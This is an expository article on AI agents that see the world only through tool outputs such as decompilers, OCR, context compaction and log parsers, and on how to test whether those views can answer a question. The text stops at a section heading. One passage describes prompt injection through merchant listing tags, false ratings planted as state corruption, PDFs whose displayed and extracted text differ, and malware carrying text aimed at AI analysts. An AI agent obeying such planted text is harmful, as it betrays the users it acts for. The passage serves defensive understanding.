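# AI agents that see the world only through tools: how conclusions go wrong and how to check them

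## What an agent sees when it works through tools

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools. It runs a command, opens a file or queries a database, reads the result and decides what to do next. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, process documents and investigate security incidents. In much of this work, the agent sees only a tool's output and not the thing the output describes, so a mistake in the output can lead the agent to a wrong conclusion.

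Suppose a security team asks an agent whether a program is malicious. The program arrives as a compiled file of machine code, which people and language models read poorly. So the agent runs a decompiler, which turns machine code back into something resembling source code, and another tool that lists the strings (stretches of readable text) in the file. On a long job, it also rereads notes it wrote earlier. It then decides from this material whether the program steals passwords, without having watched the program run.

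*When Binaries Talk Back* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) lists the inputs to agents that analyse programs: strings, symbols, decompiler output, logs, metadata, tool summaries, reports and retained notes. All the agents examined in *Challenges and Future Directions in Agentic Reverse Engineering Systems* (Radey, West and Fawaz, 2026) decompile the program, and some can also run it. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* describes a prototype that classifies software as malicious or benign without human help, using several decompilers and sandboxes for analysing memory. In one of the published examples, the agent misread a function as a defence against debuggers. A checking tool flagged the claim as unsupported, and an update to the rules of the decompiler whose output the agent was reading later resolved the problem.

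### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs through, and most agents follow the same pattern. A surrounding program, the harness, sends the model a prompt containing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model replies with either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it requests a call, the harness runs the tool, appends the output to the prompt and sends the whole prompt to the model again. The cycle repeats until the model gives the user a final answer.

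Each new prompt in Codex begins with the entire previous prompt, so a tool result from the third step is normally still in the prompt at the thirtieth. If that result was wrong, the model made every decision in between with the error in its input, and the basic loop has no step for rechecking earlier results.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security*, use "perception" for the step that turns raw material such as disassembly, execution traces or log entries into text the model can reason over. Two terms help describe this step. The ground truth is what the question is about: the program's actual behaviour, the page as printed, the full conversation, or the events that occurred. A view is what a tool returns after transforming the ground truth, and the agent reads nothing of the ground truth beyond that view.

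The term "ground truth" is used in different ways, and Anthropic's *Building effective agents* applies it to tool results themselves. This does little harm when a coding agent is asked whether the tests pass, because the test output is almost exactly what the question is about. The term fits the malware case poorly, because decompiled code is a reconstruction. It may be an excellent guide to what a program does on a victim's machine, but the agent still needs some reason to trust it.

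Researchers often express the same distinction as a partially observable Markov decision process, a mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. At step *t* the environment is in some state *s*<sub>t</sub>, which the agent cannot access. The agent receives an observation *o*<sub>t</sub>. The observation function *O*(*o*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) gives the probability of each observation in that state. *AgentRobustBench* (2026) applies the model to tool use and counts the outputs of earlier tool calls as part of the observation. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) writes the function as *O*(*o*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>), so what the agent sees also depends partly on its action *a*<sub>t</sub>, including which tool it picked. The observation may be incomplete or noisy, so the agent has to infer the state from its whole history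 of observations.

### What four common tools take in, return and discard

A decompiler turns a compiled program into source-like code, usually resembling C. It can only work from what the compiler left behind. *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation* (Shimane, Yoda and colleagues, 2026) explains that variable names, function names, comments and much type information are often partly or wholly lost in compilation. Loops and conditionals become jumps, and the compiler's optimisations obscure the structure further. *SoK* (2026), a review of source-code recovery with language models, describes compilation as many-to-one because different source programs can yield the same machine code, so no decompiler can recover the original with certainty. Conventional decompilers leave visible signs where their analysis ran out, such as placeholder types, synthetic variable names and raw memory offsets. *When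 LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (2026) contrasts these visible gaps with the output of language models that rewrite the code and may introduce their own symbols.

An OCR (optical character recognition) system converts an image of a page into text. Newer systems also return headings, tables and formulas, in a format such as Markdown or HTML. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OCR in the Foundation Model Era*, ask for "faithful transcription", meaning that the output should contain everything visible on the page within an agreed scope, and that the image should support every element of the output. The output leaves out much of the page's appearance by design. Plain Markdown or HTML generally also omits the position of each element, so an agent that doubts a figure cannot trace it to its place on the page.

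A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's context with a summary so that the agent can keep working. Codex compacts automatically once the conversation passes a set length, and *Automatic Context Compaction* (Navid, 2025) describes a similar feature for agents built with Anthropic's software. What the summary leaves out depends on the model that wrote it and the instructions that model had. The summary may also be hard to inspect. In current versions of Codex, for example, the compacted history includes an encrypted item, which a builder cannot simply read to find out what was kept.

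A log parser turns the lines that running software writes about itself into structured records. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, gives the example of two lines from a web server, "Jetty bound to port 62267" and the same message with port 62258. The parser separates out header fields such as the time and severity, reduces both messages to one template with a placeholder for the port, and lists the port numbers as parameters. The full output therefore keeps the port numbers, but *VarParser* (2026) objects that existing parsing methods preserve only the templates and discard the variable parts.

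Builders also feed the output of one of these tools into another. *Malaika* (2026) presents a malware-analysis agent for Android apps that can request a summary of any function. A tool generates the summary from decompiled code. This saves space in the context window, but a summarizer that reads only the decompiled code cannot restore what the decompiler left out.

### How a view misleads

Loss occurs when something in the ground truth is missing from the agent's view. For example, an agent cannot tell from a parsed log which address a login came from if the parser replaced every address with a placeholder. *LogICL* (2025) skips parsing partly to keep details such as IP addresses. An agent can also cause loss by reading only part of what it has. Decompiled programs are often too long for the context window, and Radey and colleagues point out that an agent reading one in sections misses functions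 and variables defined outside the current section.

Invented content is anything a tool adds to the view that is not in the ground truth, such as a table row that an OCR model returns but that is not on the page. Li and colleagues connect such errors with weak visual evidence, such as low resolution or an unfamiliar layout, where a generative model may rely on what it has learned about pages in general. A tool that replaces the right characters with wrong ones both loses and invents content. In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks* (2026), the instructions for an agent that copies tables out of clinical trial protocols include a warning that a broken text encoding "yields well-formed rows full of wrong characters". This is a silent fault, a wrong tool result that is well formed and carries no error message.

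A tool can also work perfectly and pass on something false that an attacker wrote. For example, a malicious program might contain a line of text describing it as a harmless configuration parser, and a string extractor would return that line exactly. Comparing the tool's output with the file would turn up no discrepancy, since the file does contain the line. The error comes afterwards, when the agent concludes that the description is true because it appears in the program.

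Someone can build a document so that humans and machines read different things. For example, a PDF page can display "safe" while the text extractor returns "fraud". Liu and Ming (2026), in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, explain that the PDF format handles page drawing and text extraction separately, which supports search and accessibility, and that the standard does not require the two to agree. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (2026) describes the same kind of mismatch in Office files. Comparing the extracted text with the displayed page would expose the problem, but ordinarily nobody does this. The user sees the page, the model receives the text, and each version looks complete.

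### Who wrote the text

Text that an attacker controls can reach an agent as a command or as a false fact. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) illustrates both with a user who asks an agent to order from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. Each merchant controls the tags on its own listing, so a dishonest one can use them to tell the agent to ignore the other restaurants. If the agent obeys, this is prompt injection, in which an agent follows text in material it reads as if its user had given the instruction.

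The merchant can instead use the tags to claim a higher platform rating than the restaurant has. The agent then compares the ratings, as the user asked, and orders from the wrong place. This is state corruption, an attack that gives the agent false information about its environment without giving it an instruction. A safeguard that looks for commands, or for actions that conflict with the user's request, may miss it.

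Both attacks work because tool results rarely identify who wrote each part. A browser tool may merge an article, the advertisements around it and the readers' comments into one run of text, and the model has to guess from the wording which is which. The missing information is called provenance. It covers where an observation came from, who controls its content and which tools transformed it. Naming one source is seldom enough, because a record and its contents can have different origins. Santos-Grueiro draws this distinction with the example of a trusted tracing tool that logs an event as a suspicious program runs. The record is good evidence that the event happened because the tool made it, but the program chose the data inside it, and malware authors have begun to plant text meant for AI analysts.

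### Going back to the original

Some agents can return to the original when a view looks doubtful. The agent that copies clinical trial tables, for example, has the PDF itself. It first runs a script that examines the file and directs it to either the stored text or an image of the page. Malaika's agent can widen its view by asking for a function's callers or a summary of the surrounding class, but neither shows the app running.

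Other agents cannot go back to the original data. A document service may pass the model only extracted text, and a logging system may have stored the templates and deleted the original lines. Compaction, which replaces earlier context with a summary, can create the same problem partway through a task. A guide from Anthropic lists two other ways to manage a full context window, clearing old tool results and writing notes to a memory. The choice affects what the agent can recover. An agent that clears a file's contents from its context can usually open the file again. If a summary leaves out a condition that the user mentioned in passing, the agent can recover it only if the conversation was stored and the agent has some reason to look there.

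Even the original file may fall short of the ground truth. A screenshot often shows a web agent only the active tab or the part of the page that fits in the window. A program's raw bytes can also give only a partial view of what it does. As Radey and colleagues note, a program may load code that is encrypted or that it downloads later, so some behaviour appears only when it runs. Observing the program as it runs gives a record of one run on one machine, and hostile programs commonly use timeouts to hinder monitoring.

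Someone building an agent therefore needs to know whether a view is good enough for the question at hand, and demanding direct access to the ground truth is of little use. A view is good enough if it distinguishes any two situations in which the question has different answers. A list of strings can show whether a web address appears in readable form in a file, but not whether the program ever contacts that address. A log reduced to templates is enough to count how often a server started, but not to find out which port it used.

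## Deciding whether a view can answer the question

As explained in the previous section, a view must differ between any two situations in which the question has different answers. Suppose *x* is a situation, *T*(*x*) is the view a tool returns for it, and *q*(*x*) is the correct answer to the agent's question. The view has distinguishability for that question if, for any two situations *x* and *x*′, *q*(*x*) = *q*(*x*′) whenever *T*(*x*) = *T*(*x*′).

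Widely used log parsers sometimes remove the detail needed to answer a question. *Log-based Anomaly Detection Without Log Parsing* (Le and Zhang, 2021) gives an example from the logs of Blue Gene/L, a supercomputer. The parser Drain reduced "machine check enable" and "machine check interrupt" to the same template, "machine check *". The first message records normal behaviour and the second an anomaly, so an agent that receives only the template cannot tell which occurred.

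A builder can apply the test directly by running the tool on pairs of situations known to have different answers and comparing the outputs. If the outputs for any pair are identical, that proves the view is inadequate. Finding no identical outputs is weaker evidence that the view is adequate, because an untested pair may still produce them.

### What reasoning over a view can add

The test is all or nothing, and a builder may also want to know how much a view loses. Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The mutual information *I*(*q*; *x*) is the average amount by which knowing *x* reduces uncertainty about *q*. For any tool that works from *x* alone, the data processing inequality states:

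*I*(*q*; *T*(*x*)) ≤ *I*(*q*; *x*)

Processing can preserve information about the answer or lose it, but cannot add any. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) explains that information disappears when different messages converge to the same message. The two sides are equal when the view keeps everything in *x* that bears on *q*. If *x* fully determines the answer, equality is the same as passing the test.

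The agent's own reasoning is one more processing step, so the data processing inequality applies to it too. The agent cannot restore what the view left out by thinking for longer, summarising the view again, or polling several copies of the model that all read the same view. New information has to come from background knowledge or another tool.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured this kind of loss in messages between agents. In one example, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered and another knows which type arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50%, whatever it has seen. Exchanging these estimates leaves one bit of uncertainty about the match, while exchanging the connector types leaves none. Chu and Shen also calculated the loss in advance for nine settings of a related task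 with noisy sensors. In every setting, the result was within 0.020 nats (about 0.03 bits) of the extra prediction error measured when the agents, running a 27-billion-parameter model, shared only probabilities.

A complete message can still lead to a wrong answer. When Chu and Shen sent the same model an entire 1,024-entry lookup table in compressed form, it answered 22 of 25 questions correctly, and all 25 with eight times the reasoning allowance. More reasoning helped because the answer was in the message, so it is useful to check whether an agent received the evidence before giving it more reasoning. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) does this for agents that use long simulator reports by searching every tool result an agent received for the value it needed. This separates agents that never saw the value from those that saw it and still answered wrongly.

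An agent can make up for a poor view by getting the answer another way, though this has drawbacks. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan, 2026) studied an agent that diagnoses faults from records of Linux kernel activity. The agent's harness cut long tool results at a fixed length, which affected 3,827 of 11,189 results. Among the cut results, one field reached the model in 4.7% of calls and another in 99.3%, only because of where they appeared in the text.

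In a controlled experiment, the agent named the faulty process in 15 of 15 runs with the cut and 14 of 15 without it. The process was the busiest in the trace, so it also appeared at the top of other tables. The median number of tool calls rose from 53 without the cut to 68 with it, and to 76 when the researchers reordered the fields so that the cut removed the list naming the process. On a production trace where the faulty process did not stand out, the agent succeeded in 0 of 5 runs with the cut and 3 of 6 without it. Sehgal and colleagues do not regard these few runs as proof that the cut alone explains the lower accuracy they saw in wider use.

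### How a log parser builds its view

*An Evaluation Study on Log Parsing and Its Use in Log Mining* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2016) illustrates parsing with ten log lines from the Hadoop Distributed File System (HDFS), which splits large files into blocks and stores copies on several machines. The lines follow one block as the system allocates it, two machines receive copies and report back, and a check succeeds almost five hours later. One line reads "Received block blk_904791815409399662 of size 67108864 from /10.250.18.114".

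To reduce such a line to a template, the parser must identify which words stay the same each time the event occurs and which vary. One parser, SLCT, counts how often each word appears in each position, while another, IPLoM, starts by grouping messages of the same length. With asterisks for the varying parts, the line becomes "Received block * of size * from *", and the parser assigns every line with that template to the same event type.

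The ten lines yield six templates. The parser outputs a list of these templates and a structured log that reduces each line to a time and an event number. A detector can then count how often each event occurs in each block. For this block, the counts are 1, 2, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The detector that He and colleagues used learns which combinations of counts are common and flags blocks whose counts are far from them. It requires the block number for each line, so that number has to be kept somewhere even though the template omits it.

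The following illustration uses invented figures. Suppose that 4% of blocks arrive truncated, and that the only trace is a smaller size in the "Received block" line. An agent reading templates can still count the blocks received, but a truncated block and an intact one look identical. Its uncertainty about any one block is

−0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.24 bits

and the template removes none of it. However long the agent reasons, its best estimate stays at 4%. It could answer "intact" every time and be right for 96% of blocks, so a high accuracy score would not expose the problem. If it could see the size and knew what size to expect, the uncertainty would fall to zero. It could also ask the file system for the block's length, or learn from an incident report that one machine had been truncating blocks that day.

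As with the web server's port numbers, the parser can list the size separately, but the size is lost when the next stage takes only the template. *What Information Contributes to Log-based Anomaly Detection?* (2024) explains why designers of detectors might leave the values out. Most values are specific to one system and have no consistent format or range, which makes them hard to model. The detector DeepLog deals with this by checking the values of each template in a separate model.

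According to the survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), operations software usually parses logs, aggregates the events by service, machine or request, and then scores the result for anomalies. An agent that reads only the scores can miss information lost in any of these three steps.

### Distinguishability and minimality

Shin, Khan and colleagues (2021), in *A Theoretical Framework for Understanding the Relationship between Log Parsing and Anomaly Detection*, worked out what an ideal parser would keep. They treat a parser as a function τ that maps each message to a simpler result, such as a template. Applying τ to every message in a log *l* gives the parsed log τ\*(*l*), and doing this for a whole set of logs *L* gives the set τ\*\*(*L*). If *L*<sub>n</sub> contains the normal logs and *L*<sub>a</sub> the abnormal ones, the parser distinguishes them if and only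 if

τ\*\*(*L*<sub>n</sub>) ∩ τ\*\*(*L*<sub>a</sub>) = ∅

In other words, a normal log must never look the same as an abnormal one after parsing. This is the test from the start of the section, with the log as the situation, the parsed log as the view, and "is this log abnormal?" as the question.

Their example has two normal logs, ⟨*a*, *b*, *c*⟩ and ⟨*b*, *a*, *c*⟩, and one abnormal log, ⟨*a*, *b*, *d*⟩. A parser maps messages *a* and *b* to 1, *c* to 2 and *d* to 3. Both normal logs become ⟨1, 1, 2⟩ and the abnormal one becomes ⟨1, 1, 3⟩, so the parser passes because the abnormal log still differs from the normal ones. It would fail if the question were whether *a* happened before *b*, because the parsed logs no longer show the order.

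A parser that leaves every message unchanged would also pass, so Shin and colleagues add a second condition, minimality. A parser is minimal if no other parser keeps normal and abnormal logs apart with fewer distinct results. The parser in the example uses three results, but two are enough, one for *a*, *b* and *c* and another for *d*. Fewer results give a detector fewer features to learn from, which generally makes learning easier.

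The two conditions help locate the cause of poor detection. If the parser meets both, the problem is in the detector. If the parser keeps the logs apart but is not minimal, a perfect detector could still succeed, though a better parser might help a real one considerably. If the parser does not keep the logs apart, some errors are unavoidable.

Applying the definitions requires logs already labelled normal or abnormal, and it assumes that the raw normal logs differ from the raw abnormal ones. Trying every possible parser to find the ideal one is impractical, because even ten distinct messages can be grouped in 115,975 ways.

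### Why parsing accuracy is a poor guide

He et al. ran the same detector on more than 11 million HDFS log lines, changing only the parser. The data contained 16,838 known anomalies.

| Parser | Parsing accuracy | Anomalies found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLCT | 0.83 | 10,935 | 7,515 |
| LogSig | 0.87 | 10,678 | 413 |
| IPLoM | 0.99 | 10,720 | 278 |
| Correct templates | 1.00 | 11,195 | 278 |

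The log parsers SLCT and LogSig differ by four percentage points in accuracy, but SLCT led to 18 times as many false alarms. Replacing LogSig with the far more accurate IPLoM eliminated only 135 more false alarms. He et al. conclude that 4% parsing errors on critical events can make log mining worse by an order of magnitude. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment compared whole parsers and did not isolate the events responsible. The number of real anomalies detected barely changed between parsers, and even correct templates left a third of all real anomalies undetected.

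*Impact of Log Parsing on Deep Learning-Based Anomaly Detection* (Khan, Shin and colleagues, 2023) tested 13 parsers with seven detectors on three datasets. It found no strong correlation between parsing accuracy and detection accuracy on any of three measures of parsing accuracy. One detector had an F1 score of 0.73 with a parser whose accuracy was 0.37, but only 0.10 with a parser whose accuracy was 0.40. (F1 combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of anomalies found, and a perfect score is 1.) The two parsers had got different messages right, and the accuracy measures give every message equal weight.

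Khan and colleagues tested several parsers and detectors, but their evidence comes mainly from one dataset, a reduced version of HDFS with about 300,000 messages. They set aside the OpenStack dataset because no detector found any anomalies in it. The Hadoop test set had only 11 logs, and four detectors classified all of them as abnormal regardless of the parser. In the HDFS data, some correlations reached about 0.65, just below the 0.7 that the researchers counted as strong.

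They also tested distinguishability directly by merging templates until at least one normal log looked the same as an abnormal one. F1 fell for every detector. On HDFS, DeepLog's average fell from 0.676 to 0.508, while the average for a support vector machine, a simpler method, fell from 0.876 to 0.832. Because the merging started with the most common templates, it changed many messages, which may account for part of the drop.

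Failing the test does not always matter much. Four of the parsers failed it on HDFS without any merging, but removing nine or fewer of the 15,026 normal logs let each one pass. Passing it does not guarantee good results either. The parser LogCluster produced 39,998 templates for a dataset that has 26. Nearly all of them appeared in only normal or only abnormal logs, yet DeepLog's F1 with this parser was only 0.263. Khan and colleagues attribute this to the excessive number of features, which is a failure of minimality.

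*DeepParse* (Shetaia and Kauffman, 2026) presents a parser that corrects a milder form of the same fault. A language model reads 50 sample lines and writes patterns that match the variable parts, and Drain then applies those patterns to the whole log. The researchers compared this parser with ordinary Drain on a company's production logs, using the anomaly detector LogBERT. On authentication logs, F1 rose from 0.912 to 0.947 and daily false alarms fell from 147 to 96. On configuration logs, F1 rose from 0.901 to 0.939 and daily false alarms fell from 211 to 123. The researchers labelled the anomalies themselves and tried only one detector.

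They also inspected 50 of the false alarms that occurred with ordinary Drain and traced 68% to identifiers that Drain failed to replace. Each new block number looked like a new kind of event, so LogBERT flagged it.

This explains how better parsing can improve detection in one study while parsing accuracy is a poor predictor of detection in another. A parsing error does harm when it merges a normal event with an abnormal one, or when it splits an ordinary event into many that look new. DeepParse removed many splitting errors, so accuracy and detection both improved. The HDFS results show that two parsers with similar overall accuracy can make very different numbers of harmful errors. Khan and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a parser first by how well it keeps normal and abnormal logs apart, and then by how few templates it produces.

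These experiments all used trained detectors, not language-model agents. Surplus templates may do less harm to an agent, which can often recognise that two templates differ only in a block number. Merged templates are as serious for an agent as for any other reader, because the text no longer shows the difference between the messages.

### Reading the raw log instead

An agent or detector can avoid parsing errors by working from the original log lines. Le and Zhang's detector, NeuralLog, converts each raw message into a numerical representation of its meaning and then classifies sequences of messages. It achieved F1 scores above 0.95 on four public datasets. On Blue Gene/L, an older method that counts templates scored 0.46 with the Drain parser and 0.29 with Spell. According to *LogICL*, mistaken templates also make familiar events look like formats the model has never seen.

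Raw text is not always better than parsed text. Khan and colleagues describe a study by Wu and others in which parsing logs with Drain generally improved detection, although some neural networks performed about as well without it. An exact copy of a log can also contain false statements that an attacker put there.

Log volume is the main obstacle to having a language model read every line. He et al. cite a rate of 120 to 200 million lines an hour for large modern systems. *On Sequence-to-Sequence Models for Automated Log Parsing* (Sorrenti and Miranskyy, 2026) extrapolates from 400 examples to estimate that having hosted language models label the fields in every line would cost between $600 and about $107,925 per million lines, depending on the model. At 120 million lines an hour, even the cheapest model would cost $72,000 an hour, and it was the least accurate of the five tested. Sorrenti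 and Miranskyy do not recommend calling a model for every line. Reading the lines without labeling them would cost less, because most of the tokens were output for both the cheapest and the most expensive model. *LLM4Log* lists other obstacles, including delays, limited context windows and privacy rules.

An agent investigating one incident rarely needs every line. It can use templates to find the relevant part of the log, then open the original lines if the system has kept them. DeepParse reduces processing time differently, by using the language model only to write the patterns. It parsed 100 lines in 0.30 seconds, compared with 28.93 seconds for a parser that ran a 7-billion-parameter model on each line.

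A test result can go out of date, whichever method the builder chooses. Le and Zhang split the Blue Gene/L log by time and found that 94% of the distinct words in the last 40% of the log had not appeared before, although those words occurred in only 8.5% of the lines. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* warns that an agent evaluated on cleanly parsed logs will be miscalibrated in use, where templates are noisy and change. A parser that kept two events apart before a software update may merge them afterwards, so the builder needs to repeat the test when the log format changes.

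## Checking decompiled code against the program

Decompiled code is harder to check by eye than a parsed log because few people can read the machine code it came from. But a tester can compile it, run it alongside the original program and compare their behaviour. Behavioural agreement means that the two do the same thing on the inputs tested.

### From machine code to C-like text

Most decompilers follow the steps described in *CODEFUSE-DEBENCH* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026). A loader reads the file format and finds the code and data. A disassembler turns the bytes into assembly language, a readable list of processor instructions, and works out where each function begins and ends. The decompiler then translates the instructions into an intermediate representation, a uniform notation that makes every change to memory explicit. From this it infers which jumps form loops and conditions,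 which memory locations hold variables, and what type each variable has. Finally, it prints C-like text, with a `goto` wherever it found no neater structure.

Much of this is inference, because compilation discards names and comments. According to *SoK*, it also removes custom data structures and class hierarchies, and optimisation rearranges what remains. The compiler may copy a function into the places that call it, repeat a loop's body several times instead of looping, or delete code that has no effect. A function in the source may therefore have no counterpart in the decompiled text.

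*FidelityGPT*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, compares a short search function with its decompiled version. The programmer wrote `arr[len-1]` for the last element of an array. The decompiler wrote `*(_DWORD *)(4LL * a2 - 4 + a1)`, which means the four bytes starting 4 × a2 − 4 bytes after address a1. The two expressions are equivalent because each element takes up four bytes.

The expression also shows what the decompiler could not work out. `_DWORD` is a placeholder type for four bytes of unknown meaning, and `a1` and `a2` are generated names for the function's first two inputs. Ghidra, a free decompiler from the US National Security Agency, uses `undefined4` for such a type, `uVar1` for a variable and names beginning with `DAT_` for data at a fixed address. Placeholders like these often stop the output from compiling.

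Traditional decompilers also make mistakes that show no sign in their output. Liu, Huang and colleagues describe a function that takes five signed integers and returns the position of the first one that is not greater than zero. The decompiler Angr produced a tidy chain of conditions but declared the inputs as unsigned integers, which cannot be negative. Read as an unsigned 32-bit number, −1 becomes 4,294,967,295, so Angr's version treats it as positive and moves on to the next input. Ghidra's version was harder to read, with one result written as `(0 < e) + 4`, but it handled negative inputs correctly. An agent choosing between the two by appearance would probably choose Angr's incorrect version.

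### Why language models fill the gaps

Some language-model decompilers refine the output of a traditional decompiler, and others write C directly from assembly language. Both kinds are meant to produce code that looks as if a programmer wrote it. To turn `*(_DWORD *)(a1 + 40)` into ordinary C, a model has to supply a data structure and a field name. It might write `packet->length`, which is much easier to read, but the original expression gives no evidence that `a1` points to a packet.

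Training encourages this. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less*, by Liu, Raff and Micinski, examines the training objective of LLM4Decompile, which learns to predict the original source code one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If *x* is the model's input and *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>n</sub> are the tokens of the source, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise

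−Σ log *P*<sub>θ</sub>(*y*<sub>t</sub> | *y*<sub>1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>t−1</sub>, *x*)

The sum is smallest when the model gives a high probability to every token the programmer wrote. Programmers write real types and field names and have no reason to write the placeholder `undefined4`, so a model that leaves it in scores worse than one that guesses well. The formula doesn't measure whether the finished function works.

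Another system, SK2Decompile, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. An attempt scores zero if it does not compile. Otherwise, it scores 1 plus the overlap between its placeholder names and those in a reference version. A second phase rewards names similar to the originals. An attempt can therefore get the highest score even if it behaves differently from the original program.

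Liu, Raff and Micinski compared the code that eight language-model systems produced with the original source. Some of these systems refine a decompiler's output, and for those they also compared the text before and after refinement. The refining systems removed between 40% and 98% of the placeholders and other decompiler vocabulary, except for DeGPT, which removed 16%. DeGPT edits the decompiler's text in place, and they ran it on a newer Qwen model.

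They also inspected 60 outputs that contained new names. Only 12% of the names referred to things that did not exist in the program. Most of the others were new names or substitutes for something real, often a standard library function in place of the project's own. This makes the errors harder to see, as with newer OCR models, which can produce plausible wrong text instead of garbled characters.

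### Three increasingly strict tests

The easiest test for decompiled code is whether it compiles. A stricter one runs the compiled function on the inputs supplied with a benchmark and checks the outputs. The strictest of the three generates many new inputs and compares the function's output with the original's on each one.

*SoK* counted 53 metrics in 22 papers on recovering source code with language models, and 16 of the papers ran the recovered code. The researchers add a check between compiling and passing tests to see whether another program can call the function. A function may compile but still fail this check because, for example, it takes the wrong number of inputs. They compiled 500 C functions for nine types of processor, at five optimisation levels, with and without symbol names, which gave 45,000 samples.

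The best system they tested, Agent4Decompile, sends compiler errors and test failures back to the model for repair. It produced a callable function for 64% of the samples and one that passed the tests for 58%, compared with 42% and 26% for LLM4Decompile working from Ghidra's output. In a smaller experiment, one round of compiler feedback raised a general-purpose model's test pass rate by about a quarter, but its gain in readability over the decompiler's text shrank by 18%.

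Choosing a model's input by how often its decompiled code compiles can mean choosing the input that produces working code less often. In *Does Representation Matter?*, Pelayo-Benedet, Borgolte and Rodríguez gave five models 306 functions as assembly language and as three levels of intermediate representation. When GPT-4o-mini worked from assembly language, 10.6% of its output failed to compile, compared with 28.4% when it worked from the highest-level representation. But only 13.7% of all attempts from assembly language passed every test, compared with 32.8% from the highest-level representation.

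Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, passed every test in 74.8% of attempts when working from assembly language, compared with 67.4% from the highest-level representation. The experiment used code compiled without optimisation and models released between July 2024 and May 2025, so these rates may not apply to released software or current models.

Few outputs in this experiment passed some tests but failed others, so Pelayo-Benedet and colleagues conclude that models tend either to reconstruct a function's meaning fully or to fail. But the tests are too weak to establish full reconstruction. The tests come from ExeBench, a collection of C functions with ten tests each, and Liu, Raff and Micinski found an ExeBench function for which two models wrote faulty versions that passed all ten.

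### A faulty rewrite that passes ten tests

The function, `decode6`, converts a position number into a column and row on a grid. It divides the grid into vertical bands six columns wide, and the last band has whatever columns remain. For example, on a grid 16 columns wide and 8 rows high, the first two bands hold 6 × 8 = 48 cells each, so position 100 (counting from zero) falls in the last band, which is four columns wide.

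The original program stores the fixed width of six separately from the width of the current band. SK2Decompile's rewrite uses one variable for both, and on reaching the last band it changes that variable from 6 to 4. It then uses 4 in calculations that still need 6:

| Step | Original | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Cells before the last band | 2 × 8 × 6 = 96 | 2 × 8 × 4 = 64 |
| Position within the last band | 100 − 96 = 4 | 100 − 64 = 36 |
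| Column | 2 × 6 + remainder of 4 ÷ 4 = 12 | 2 × 4 + remainder of 36 ÷ 4 = 8 |
| Row | 7 − 4 ÷ 4 = 6 | 7 − 36 ÷ 4 = −2 |

The original returns (12, 6) and the rewrite returns (8, −2), a row that does not exist. Both widths are six until the last band, and none of the ten supplied tests reaches that band, so the tests cannot distinguish the correct function from the faulty one. The rewrite matched the original on 70 of 100 generated inputs.

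LLM4Decompile made a different mistake in the same function. The original uses division to check whether a position is in the last band, but the rewrite uses multiplication. On a grid of 10<sup>10</sup> columns and 10<sup>9</sup> rows, the product is about 10<sup>19</sup>, which is too large for a signed 64-bit integer. It wraps around to a negative number, so the rewrite places even position 0 in the last band. The rewrite also passed all ten tests but matched the original on only 66 of the 100 generated inputs. The code from Ghidra and from Hex-Rays, a commercial decompiler, matched on all 100.

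### Comparing behaviour on generated inputs

Liu, Raff and Micinski's testing tool, Decompile-Diverge, writes a small program for each function that can run the function on data from a file. A fuzzer, which generates and varies inputs automatically, then explores the original function and builds a fixed set of inputs. Decompile-Diverge runs the original and the decompiled version on this set and looks for crashes, hangs and differences in return values, bytes written and global variables. It ignores the processor's registers and most temporary memory, whose layout can change when the code is rebuilt.

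A function counts as matched only if it agrees with the original on every input in the set. The matched rate is still an upper limit on true agreement, because the inputs do not run all the code. For functions from GitHub, they covered an average of 90% of lines and 82% of branches.

The researchers first used the tool on 2,511 functions from four collections that developers of language-model decompilers already use. Three of the collections include tests. Of the 12,133 decompiled functions that passed every supplied test, 4.9% diverged from the original on the generated inputs. About three quarters of those gave a different result without crashing. The highest rate of divergence for any one system on a single collection was 13%.

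They then tested 291 functions from GitHub libraries that had no published tests for individual functions. The table gives percentages of all 291 functions.

| System | Compiles | Matches | Diverges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75 | 74 | 1 |
| LLM4Decompile, refining Ghidra | 90 | 62 | 28 |
| DeGPT with Qwen, refining Ghidra | 74 | 69 | 5 |
| Hex-Rays | 81 | 78 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2, refining Hex-Rays | 80 | 71 | 9 |
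| SK2Decompile, refining Hex-Rays | 41 | 32 | 9 |
| GLM-5.2, from assembly language | 41 | 28 | 13 |

Nearly all of the Ghidra output that compiled also behaved correctly, but almost a third of the functions that compiled after LLM4Decompile refined them did not. While 42 functions matched only after LLM4Decompile refined them, 77 matched only in Ghidra's version. No refining system produced as many matching functions as the decompiler it started from.

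Invented names were a warning sign. Among GitHub functions that compiled, 53% of those with a new field, type or called function diverged, compared with 20% of the rest. The new names may not have caused the errors, because functions that use many custom types may be harder to decompile. A builder can still have an agent flag names that appear in the rewrite but not in the decompiler's output, and check those places against the assembly.

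Decompile-Diverge needs the original source code, which someone analysing malware rarely has, so it is more useful for choosing a decompiler than for checking one during an investigation. These results support giving the agent the traditional decompiler's output, or at least keeping that output available beside any rewrite of it.

### Vulnerabilities that disappear

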